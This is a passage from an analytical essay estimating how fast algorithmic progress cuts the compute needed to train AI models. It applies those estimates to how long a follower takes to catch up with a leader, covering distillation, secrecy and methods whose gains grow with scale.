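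Within a family, capability *C* rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

The slope *k* is the return to compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Three families had enough data to estimate *k*, all of them generations of Meta's Llama models with four sizes each, and the average was 0.168. With that value, Ho, Denain and colleagues calculated *b* for the most capable models at each date and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency factor is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

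The denominator, *k*, is again the weak point. Using Llama 2 alone, *k* is 0.20 and the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 a year. Using Llama 3.1 alone, *k* is 0.12 and the factor is 20. Including the statistical uncertainty in each family's result, the range is 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, but they had no good reason to leave it out.

They tried several other methods, mostly as checks:

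| Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *k* from families, most capable models (main estimate) | 6 | 1–50 |
| *k* from families, models with the best methods | 9 | 3–40 |
| *k* from all models together, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Tracking the least compute for a given capability | 10 (median) | 2–400 |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7–40 |

The lowest figure is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line through all the models attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. The 10 is the median across ten overlapping bands of capability. Four of the bands gave 5 or less and two gave 300 or more, so the median is not very informative.

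The regression that produced 20 is the most relevant to Whitfill's argument because it controls for release date but not for differences between developers. Its implied return to compute, *k*, is about 0.12, lower than the average within families. This would be expected if developers with smaller compute budgets tended to use better methods, in which case 20 is too high. But Llama 3.1 alone also has a *k* of 0.12, so the difference could easily be noise.

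The family method doesn't show a ninefold overstatement. It measures *k* without the comparison between developers that worried Whitfill, and it still finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year. But twelve models from one company are limited evidence, and the bottom of the range is consistent with almost no progress.

The main estimate also excludes models trained on the outputs of a stronger model (*distillation*). Such models look very efficient if one ignores the compute that went into the stronger model. Including them lowered the estimate only slightly, to a factor of about 5 a year, perhaps because developers often don't disclose which models are distilled.

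### Ten times a year, or 30%?

Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, reviewed the literature in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, the source of the range of values in the previous section. The error bars on the published estimates he plotted run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives some of the highest central estimates, at 16 to 60 times a year. Ho's own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he says his answer might vary from day to day.

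Ho's guess is higher than the results of either of his papers mainly because it is meant to cover all the training that goes into a finished model, including what happens after pre-training. Published estimates capture little of this later training, since developers rarely reveal how much compute it takes. The gains from it may be large. By one estimate that Ho cites, the step to early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests as much as using about ten times the compute would have.

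Ho argues for at least "several times a year" partly because different methods support it, but he acknowledges that they share many of the same flaws, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. He also notes that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Judging by how MMLU scores rise with compute in other GPT models, that is an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. Developers may train their models with particular tests in mind, which would exaggerate progress, so Ho lowers his guess slightly.

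If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient. This bothers Ho because the two models are built along fairly similar lines. He thinks better training data explains much of the efficiency gain, along with a few old inventions whose benefits grow as models get bigger.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, starts from the same puzzle but reaches a much lower number. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning method have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. His count begins after the arrival of the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, and assumes sensible settings for it. He allows a factor of 3 for running only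 part of the network on each token, 1.5 for five smaller changes together, and 2 for tricks that researchers haven't studied, which multiply to 9. An earlier version of the essay put the total at 3 to 5, and he raised it after readers objected.

But Byrnes is counting only one kind of progress. He lists four others: techniques that let a model handle much longer texts, engineering that gets more out of particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reasoning that are hard to express as a saving at all. He considers most of these important and doesn't put a yearly rate on any of them. So the two authors could both be right, as the definitions show:

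| Estimate | What counts as progress | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Better methods and text in pre-training, for a given loss | 2.8 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Anything that lowers training compute for a given result across 38 tests, without distillation | 6 |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | Better methods and data in all stages of training | 10 |
| Byrnes | Core learning methods since the Transformer | 1.3 |

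The lag formula needs a broad definition of algorithmic progress, because a follower trying to match the leader's model benefits from better data as much as from a better network design, if it can get the data. For a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and fixed hardware, an annual factor of 1.3 gives a lag of nearly nine years, compared with 12 months at Ho's figure of 10. If the rival's hardware grows fivefold a year, the lags fall to 15 months and 7 months, respectively.

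### A $73 copy of GPT-2

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In early 2026, nanochat could match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after $73 of training. GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. The cost therefore fell 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year, which means it halved every nine months.

Byrnes divides the 600 into a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for engineering that makes fuller use of the hardware, 5 for better learning methods and 8 for better data. He describes this as one plausible split and didn't check it closely. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 a year. The full 600 roughly matches the 8 months of Ho and colleagues only because it includes the gains from hardware and engineering.

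Karpathy's figures allow a rough check that doesn't depend on the split. GPT-2 took 5,376 chip-hours (32 chips for 168 hours) and nanochat took 24 (8 chips for 3 hours), a 224-fold drop. Today's chips do more operations per hour than those from 2019, so the number of operations must have fallen by less than that, and *a* was below 2.2. But GPT-2 is now an easy target, so this comparison, like the one with AlexNet, may understate progress.

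The engineering factor is easy to count twice. In one of Byrnes's examples, a developer's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The developer buys more chips, but they can't exchange data fast enough, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then find a way to get back to 60%. Inside the company this looks like a 1.5-fold gain from better software, while an outsider sees only that the developer has more chips, working as well as before.

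Multiplying the 1.5 by the growth in chips counts part of the hardware twice. Byrnes suspects that this inflates the fourfold yearly improvement that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested. In the lag formula, the same gain would raise both *a* and *g*. With a tenfold ratio and *g* = 5, changing *a* from 3 to 4.5 shortens the lag from 10 months to 9. New chips that can do less precise but faster arithmetic cause the same problem, because engineers have to adapt the training method to benefit from it. An estimate of *a* should exclude that gain if *g* already includes it.

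### Prices measure something else

Some published rates for the fall in the price of AI are much faster than these. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported that the price was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which examines the cost of running models at a given level of performance, quotes earlier estimates that prices per token fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also quotes estimates that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

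The price of using a model depends on how much compute it takes to run, what the chips cost and how much profit the seller makes, so it doesn't measure the compute needed to train the model. Training compute can rise while the compute needed to run a model falls. Suppose a developer matches an existing model with one half its size, trained on four times as much text. The smaller model takes about half as much compute per token to run, but twice as much to train, because training compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens.

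*The Price of Progress* tries to isolate the effect of better algorithms. As Byrnes quotes it, the paper looks only at open models, to exclude the effects of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware. That leaves an improvement of about threefold a year. The figure for training is similar, but Byrnes thinks the two have different causes, in which case one doesn't confirm the other. Developers keep distilling their best models into small, cheap ones, and as the best models improve, the small ones reach levels that used to require a much larger model. This makes AI cheaper to use but doesn't make the large model any easier to train.

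With a tenfold compute ratio and *g* = 5, setting *a* to 13 in the lag formula would cut the lag from 10 months to under 7. Part of that reduction would come from cheaper chips, which *g* already reflects. An analyst who knows two rivals' budgets only in dollars can still base *a* on a price, provided it is the price of training and *g* is the growth in the follower's spending. If methods improve threefold a year and computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold, the cost of training a given model falls about fourfold a year.

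## Why a follower's rate differs from the leader's

The lag formula has so far used one value of *a* for both rivals, but a follower gets help that a leader can't. It can study the leader's finished model, train on its answers and hire the people who built it, and it knows from the start that the capability is achievable. This makes it useful to separate two rates. The *catch-up rate* is how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. The *frontier rate* is how much improved methods raise the capability of the best models each year at a given level of compute.

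The lag formula should use the catch-up rate, because a lag ends when the follower repeats something the leader has already done. This applies to both the backward and forward lags. The frontier rate and the growth of the leader's hardware determine how far the leader advances in the meantime, and so how much capability a six-month lag represents.

The catch-up rate is also easier to measure, because it takes only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring the frontier rate requires knowing what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute, and nobody has run that experiment. So researchers usually train a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

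The catch-up rate isn't necessarily faster than the leader's rate. If extra compute improves capabilities less and less at the frontier, a better method there could replace an enormous amount of compute. But the highest published estimates are of the catch-up rate.

### Sixteen times a year, or sixty

Scher, who co-wrote the work on treaty inspections, made the most direct attempt to measure it. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the result in December 2025. Scher matched Epoch AI's estimates of training compute to scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten tests. He set score thresholds five points apart. For each one, he took the models that reached it and fitted a line through those that had used less compute than any earlier model in the group.

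| Score reached | Models | Record-setters | First and last record | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023, Aug 2025 | 16 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023, Apr 2024 | 70 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023, Jul 2025 | 11 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023, Jul 2025 | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024, Jul 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024, Sep 2025 | 17 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025, Sep 2025 | 26 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025, Sep 2025 | 16 |
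| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025, Sep 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025, Sep 2025 | 2 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025, Sep 2025 | 11 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025, Sep 2025 | 6 |

Scher combined the slopes into one number by averaging them on a logarithmic scale. He chose the weights by judgment and gave the last three rows (scores of 50, 55 and 60) a weight of zero. The result was a factor of 57 a year, or a halving time of two months. The median of all twelve rows is 16 a year, or a halving time of 2.9 months. Other ways of selecting the models mostly gave factors between 10 and 100 a year.

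Without the row for a score of 45, the weighted mean falls from 57 to 25. That row starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released a model in the same range that, by Epoch AI's estimate, had used much less compute. Scher points out that this difference does not mean methods improved tenfold in a week.

The row for 20 is probably the most reliable. It has the most record-setters, it covers 28 months, and its first model, GPT-4, was probably the first to score that high. GPT-4 also starts the three rows above it, but only because the data lack weaker models from before 2023, so those lines begin too high and fall too steeply. Even in the row for 20, leaving out a single model can change the factor of 9 to anywhere between 8 and 33.

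Scher's own guess, which also takes account of other people's estimates, is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. For a tenfold compute ratio, the lags in months are:

| Catch-up factor | Follower's hardware fixed | Follower's hardware growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 12 |
| 9 (the row for 20) | 13 | 7 |
| 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 9 | 6 |
| 60 | 7 | 5 |
| 200 | 5 | 4 |

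With *a* = 3, the corresponding lags were 25 and 10 months. These figures assume that the follower is as efficient as the record-holder. Often it won't be, and the record-holder may even be the leader, using methods it hasn't shared to make a small version of its own model.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eleventh as much. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls at least 47-fold per year, but he chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

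### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the method was unreliable, mainly because the results were so scattered. They had compute requirements falling twofold a year at one level and 30,000-fold at the level below, which is hard to believe. When Scher changed which models he included, the estimate in one row dropped to 1.2 and others rose past a billion.

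Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried much the same approach but put it in an appendix, saying they had too little data. Scher found this unconvincing, since their preferred estimate rests on only twelve Llama models. Shah replied that the answer depended too much on choices that shouldn't matter, and that this was a bigger problem than the amount of data.

Shah also gave reasons to think the estimate was too high. Developers are more likely to have tuned recent models to the tests, and more test questions end up in training text over time, though he doubted that this had much effect. Scher accepted both as limitations.

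They disagreed more about reasoning. Recent models more often reason at length before answering, which Shah saw as moving part of the cost from training to use. Scher asked how this differed from the arrival of the Transformer, which everybody counts as progress. Shah answered that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of getting a result, but no longer is with reasoning models. Scher thinks the cost of running a model is usually too small to matter for catastrophic misuse, and cites a system that produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah would rather look at the hardest tasks now worth paying for, where the cost does matter.

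Shah's concern is valid in principle for a follower short of chips, which has to run its models on the same limited hardware. But it doesn't seem to explain the Qwen result. The newer model produced about seven times as many tokens on the tests, but it uses 3 billion parameters per token, compared with 72 billion for the older one. By that rough count, it needed about a third as much compute to run the tests. It also needed a tenth as much to train.

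One of Shah's objections was that the results came mostly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose makers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah agreed that he had been wrong, but remarked that this was a big change from dropping two models.

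His underlying suggestion to estimate separate rates for catching up with wasteful and efficient leaders still seems sensible, because the average describes neither. A follower pursuing a wasteful leader can remove the waste as well as benefit from new methods, so its lag will be shorter than the compute ratio implies.

Shah and Scher were not far apart by the end. Shah agreed that 3 was too low for the catch-up rate, and Scher pointed out that 60 had never been his overall view.

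### Scoring the forecasts

Both men also made a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. They estimated the least compute that any model scoring 65 would have needed by the same date in 2026:

| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval | Yearly factor implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20 (2 to 200) |
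| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13 (4 to 63) |

Shah added that he expected true catch-up progress to be slower than his forecast implied, because of the tuning and the reasoning.

The date has passed, but nobody can grade the forecasts as written, because a score of 65 no longer means what it did when they were made. The forecasts used version 3.0 of the scale, which lasted only until December 2025, as the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows. Its replacement dropped three of the ten tests and added harder ones. The best models then scored 50, compared with 73 on the old version, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. By the deadline only three of the original ten tests remained, and Artificial Analysis removed those in October 2026.

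Epoch AI's index, built in the same way as Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, is a substitute. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives that model a score of 144. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives the same score to a small Alibaba model released on 25 February 2026. Alibaba disclosed little about how it trained this model, but it uses 3 billion parameters on each token, like Qwen3-30B-A3B. If training it also took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute needed to reach that score fell nearly fivefold in five months, a rate of almost 50-fold a year. If Alibaba trained it on more text and so used twice as much compute, the rate was about 9-fold a year.

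The lower figure, 7.8 × 10²³, is inside both intervals. The higher one is inside Scher's but not Shah's, with seven months left before the deadline. Both forecasts look reasonable on this evidence, but we can't tell from it which was better. Someone could find out by running the ten old tests on small models whose training compute is known.

Small models from later in 2026 look even more impressive, but they may not have used less training compute. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model came within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. If the Qwen model uses all its parameters on every token and was trained on, say, 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took.

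### What a follower gets from the leader

Some of the help is information. A follower can read what the leader publishes, hire its staff and hear gossip. Even learning that something works helps, because the follower can stop spreading its effort over ideas that don't. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 knew the general design but not the details. Their version used roughly half the compute but was less accurate (80% against 90% on one measure). Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic had its own reasoning model working within two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1.

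When the leader, or anyone else near the frontier, releases a model's weights (its parameters), a follower can start from those instead of training from scratch. But the leader can also learn from the follower and use its open weights. American companies, for example, read DeepSeek's papers and can download its models.

Distillation is more one-sided, since the most capable model has no better model to learn from. It can also take little compute. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, compared with the trillions used in pre-training. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the distilled models matched ones that had used orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, they matched ones that had used only several times more, and the smaller distilled models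 scored far below R1. R1 scored 71.5%, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If that factor is 3, distillation effectively reduces the compute ratio from 10 to 3.3, because the follower gets the benefit all at once when the leader's model comes out. With *a* = 3 and *g* = 5, the lag falls from 10 months to just over 5.

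That is close to the 6 months that Scher's factor of 20 gives, which isn't surprising because his data include distilled models. An analyst should therefore use either a high catch-up rate or a reduced compute ratio, not both. The one-off benefit of distillation could also explain some of the highest rates in Scher's table. If distillation cuts the compute requirement fivefold within three months of a model's release, and an analyst extrapolates from only those three months, the yearly factor is 625.

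Estimates like these usually count the compute that trained the student (the distilled model) and leave out the teacher's. If a teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a student that matches it took 10²⁴, the saving looks tenfold. But training both took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer starting with neither model saves nothing. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models partly for this reason. Scher thinks they should be included, since developers will always use existing models to build new ones.

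Scher's rate is right for the lag formula as long as the follower has access to the teacher model, because the leader has already paid to train it. The rate is too high if the leader cuts off that access or never releases its best model. It is also too high as a measure of how quickly methods are improving.

Distillation can also bring a follower level with the leader but not ahead, because the student learns to produce the teacher's answers and needs another source for better ones. That source is usually reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that work, and it requires the follower's own compute and engineering. A White House memorandum from April 2026 made the stronger claim that models distilled without permission don't reach the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*,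 replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, and gave the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example. A distilled model can surpass its teacher at particular skills, but the extra ability comes from further training by its developer.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

American officials and companies say that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described attempts to extract their models' abilities. The online journal Just Security reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

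The government gave its own account in September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes how they used resellers and shared subscriptions to get around restrictions. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

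The advisory details what the companies took but doesn't estimate how much compute or time they saved. It cites the scale of the campaigns, billions of tokens, as evidence that distillation was essential. The R1 example shows that a few billion tokens can make a big difference, but not that the companies would have failed without them. Some details are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. Perhaps they mean later versions.

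*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, an Anthropic executive, thought America was six to nine months ahead and would have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation. If distillation halves the lag by reducing a compute ratio of 10, it must be worth a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.2, in compute. That agrees with Epoch AI's "several times", but Chhabra did not explain how he got his figures, and his company was lobbying for tighter controls at the time.

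China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Independent analysts mostly accept that distillation happened but question how much of China's progress it explains. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distillation gives a model a very good start in learning to reason but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress, which would continue without it. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the industry analyst Brendan Burke credits Chinese companies with making attention, the step in which a model compares each piece of text with all the others, about ten times more efficient. He thinks the chip shortage pushed them to do this.

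Companies outside China also distil their rivals' models. According to the legal research group LawAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. If most of the companies behind the leader do this, distillation is part of the ordinary catch-up rate, and the Chinese companies' only advantage over other followers is that they may do more of it.

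### Leaky secrets and scarce experiments

The leader can slow a follower by keeping its methods secret, blocking suspicious accounts or delaying the release of its best models. Chhabra said that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that were linked to distillation. If the leader uses a model only internally for its first four months, followers can't start distilling it until it is released.

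AI Futures Project doubts that secrecy can do much to keep a leader's methods from its rivals. Companies learn about each other's methods from papers, from the models' behaviour and from the researchers they hire away, and countries can also spy. Strict security would slow the leader too, because many researchers would quit if they had to work on a military base without phones. The gap in methods therefore stays small. AI Futures Project also argues that China can't gain a lead through talent, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The remaining difference between the rivals is their computing power.

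The lag formula gives a rough test of the claim about secrets. In the group's scenario, China pools a tenth of the world's AI compute in one project, while the leading American project has 15–20%. That is a ratio of 1.5 to 2, which at *a* = 3 and *g* = 5 means a lag of two to three months. The scenario has a lag of three to six. The difference leaves room for methods that take up to seven months or so to leak, at the higher ratio, so the numbers fit together. (The actual lag has averaged seven months since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure, but China had not pooled its compute.)

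The group overstates its claim about talent. In its model of a future in which AI does the research, a thousand times as many top researchers, with the same compute, speed up progress only 25-fold. The group says China's possible two- to fourfold advantage in talent barely matters by comparison. But if research speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, the exponent is ln 25 / ln 1,000, or about 0.47, and two to four times the talent makes research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, which is a considerable advantage. If compute has the remaining exponent of 0.53, a country with a fifth of its rival's compute does research 2.4 times more slowly. That outweighs even the fourfold advantage in talent, so the group's conclusion still holds, though by a smaller margin.

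The history of AI inventions mostly supports this too. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, but DeepSeek has produced important methods with much less.

If secrets leaked completely, a follower could skip the experiments and spend most of its research compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for this pattern in the filings of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with copying, but it depends on a rough estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12% when the company's video models are excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive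 because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. Still, both followers spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs, which would be strange if they already knew what worked.

Their figures also show that the shortage of compute is worst in research outside final runs. OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and about 41 times as much on the rest of its research. For Z.ai the ratios are 18 and 24. These ratios compare dollars rather than operations, and the periods differ by several months. While methods leak, the lag depends on the smaller ratios, those for final runs. If a leader kept its methods secret, its rivals would have to find their own, and the larger ratios would begin to matter.

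## When the yearly rate is not constant

The lag formula uses one value of *a* for training runs of every size and throughout the follower's wait. But some methods save far more compute on a large run than on a small one, so *a* may be lower than average for a follower with few chips. Progress can also come in jumps, and *a* may be rising because AI systems now do some of the research.

### Methods that save more on larger runs

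In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the gains that Ho and colleagues measured. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the improvements were worth little. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text made training 44% more efficient, and a newer version of the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input added 17%. The improvements also overlapped. The separate gains from four of them multiply to a factor of about 3.4, but the four together gave a factor of only 1.33. Testing parts one at a time exaggerates what each one contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T.

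The Transformer was different because its advantage grew with compute. Its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers. The Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 26 times less to reach a harder one. In a later version of the paper, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. With those exponents, every tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

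The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a mistake in how developers split compute between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers with more compute to use most of it for a bigger model and relatively little for more text. Hoffmann's 2022 scaling law, often called Chinchilla after the model trained to test it, showed that the two should grow together. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the scaling laws, the old advice wasted about a fifth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and nearly nine-tenths in a run of 2 × 10²³. Developers limited to small runs therefore gained little when the field dropped the advice.

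They then extrapolated both effects to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, their figure for the frontier in 2025. That figure comes from a trend line through many notable models, and the largest runs were bigger. The total gain over an LSTM was 21,400-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes accounted for 91% of it on a logarithmic scale. Up to 2023 the gain was 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold a year for Ho and colleagues. A later revision cut the 6,930-fold gain to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

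Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how much the gain in algorithmic efficiency depended on growing compute budgets. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold when measured along the actual growth of compute, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The first figure means that efficiency doubled about every 7 months, close to the usual estimate, and the second means that it doubled every 13 months. In the lag formula, these are yearly factors of 3.5 and 1.9. A follower with fixed hardware and a tenth of the leader's compute would wait 22 months at the first rate and 44 at the second.

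Even the slower rate may be too high to apply to today's rivals, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which serious developers made years ago. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted amounts to less than a threefold gain over eight years.

They give an example in which the choice of baseline determines whether any progress is measured. Each in a series of modern Transformers is trained with more compute than the last but with no new methods. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs keeps widening, but it doesn't grow when measured against a plain Transformer. For two rivals who both use Transformers, the second measurement is the relevant one, and *a* is 1. A follower with fixed hardware would never catch up, and one whose hardware grows fivefold a year would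 need 17 months instead of 10 to close a tenfold gap.

This problem affects some estimates of *a* more than others. When an equation is fitted to models from 2012 to 2023, the widening advantage of one old invention can look like a stream of new ones. A record of the least compute needed to reach a fixed score avoids this error because it compares models that actually reached the score. This may partly explain why Ho and colleagues found slower progress when they tried to match particular Transformers than in their main estimate. The problem also doesn't affect Scher's catch-up rates, whatever their other faults, because his models all date from 2023 or later. Byrnes's low count in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, however, relies heavily on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

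### Two lines with different slopes

The graph of capability against compute shows the effect on a follower most clearly. Suppose an old method and a new one both score 20 points at 10²⁰ FLOP. Above that, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with the old method and 15 with the new one, so the lines spread apart.

A leader training with 10²⁴ FLOP goes from 60 points to 80 when it adopts the new method. Reaching 80 points with the old method would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the leader's saving is hundredfold. A follower training with 10²² FLOP goes from 40 points to 50, which would have taken 10²³ FLOP with the old method, so its saving is only tenfold. The follower is still 10 points short of the leader's old 60-point model and would need nearly five times its compute to match it. An analyst who applied the leader's hundredfold saving to everyone would wrongly expect the follower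 to match that model already, because it has a hundredth of the leader's compute.

The correction to the lag formula is simple if both lines are straight. Let *ρ* be the slope of the new line divided by the slope of the old one, here 1.5. The follower's saving is smaller than the leader's by a factor of *R*^(*ρ* − 1), so the leader's saving has to reach *R^ρ* before the follower's reaches *R*. With fixed hardware, the lag is

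*T* = *ρ* ln *R* / ln *a*,

where *a* is the yearly saving on runs of the leader's size. For the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, *ρ* was 0.093/0.067, or about 1.4. If methods steepened the line by that much again during the follower's wait, a tenfold gap at *a* = 3 would take 35 months to close instead of 25.

If the follower's hardware grows, its runs get larger and it receives more of the benefit. The lag is then

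*T* = *ρ* ln *R* / (ln *a* + *ρ* ln *g*).

At *g* = 5 this gives 11.5 months instead of 10. Scale-dependent methods are therefore a serious handicap for a rival under a blockade and a slight one for a rival that keeps buying chips. (Forethought draws a related conclusion for treaties, which is that a cap on the size of training runs would hold for longer than the average rate suggests.)

It is unclear how strongly the gains from the next improvements will depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network on each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that puts the gain at 7-fold for runs of 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20-fold for 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain rises with compute. Reinforcement learning probably also helps more at larger scale, because a model has to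 solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. Data filtering may help small developers more than large ones, since another paper that Forethought cites found that it helps small runs but does harm when there is enough compute.

The numbers from these experiments are uncertain. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP while the conclusions concern 10²³, so the conclusions assume that the lines stay straight for more than five orders of magnitude beyond the data. To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% while keeping the result they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The 3,360-fold total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs,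 and a single change of settings cut the loss of one of the paper's LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9.

The experiments also left out data and post-training. In a February 2026 essay, Epoch AI points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Scale-dependence probably accounts for a large part of the progress measured up to 2023. It is a weaker explanation of what a follower gains now, when so much of the improvement comes from better data and post-training.

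### Gains that come in jumps

A yearly factor of 3 can come from steady small improvements or an occasional large one. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", most of them about 1.2-fold, some about twofold, and every once in a while one of about tenfold. One twofold gain and four 1.2-fold gains would be enough to produce his guess of fourfold progress a year.

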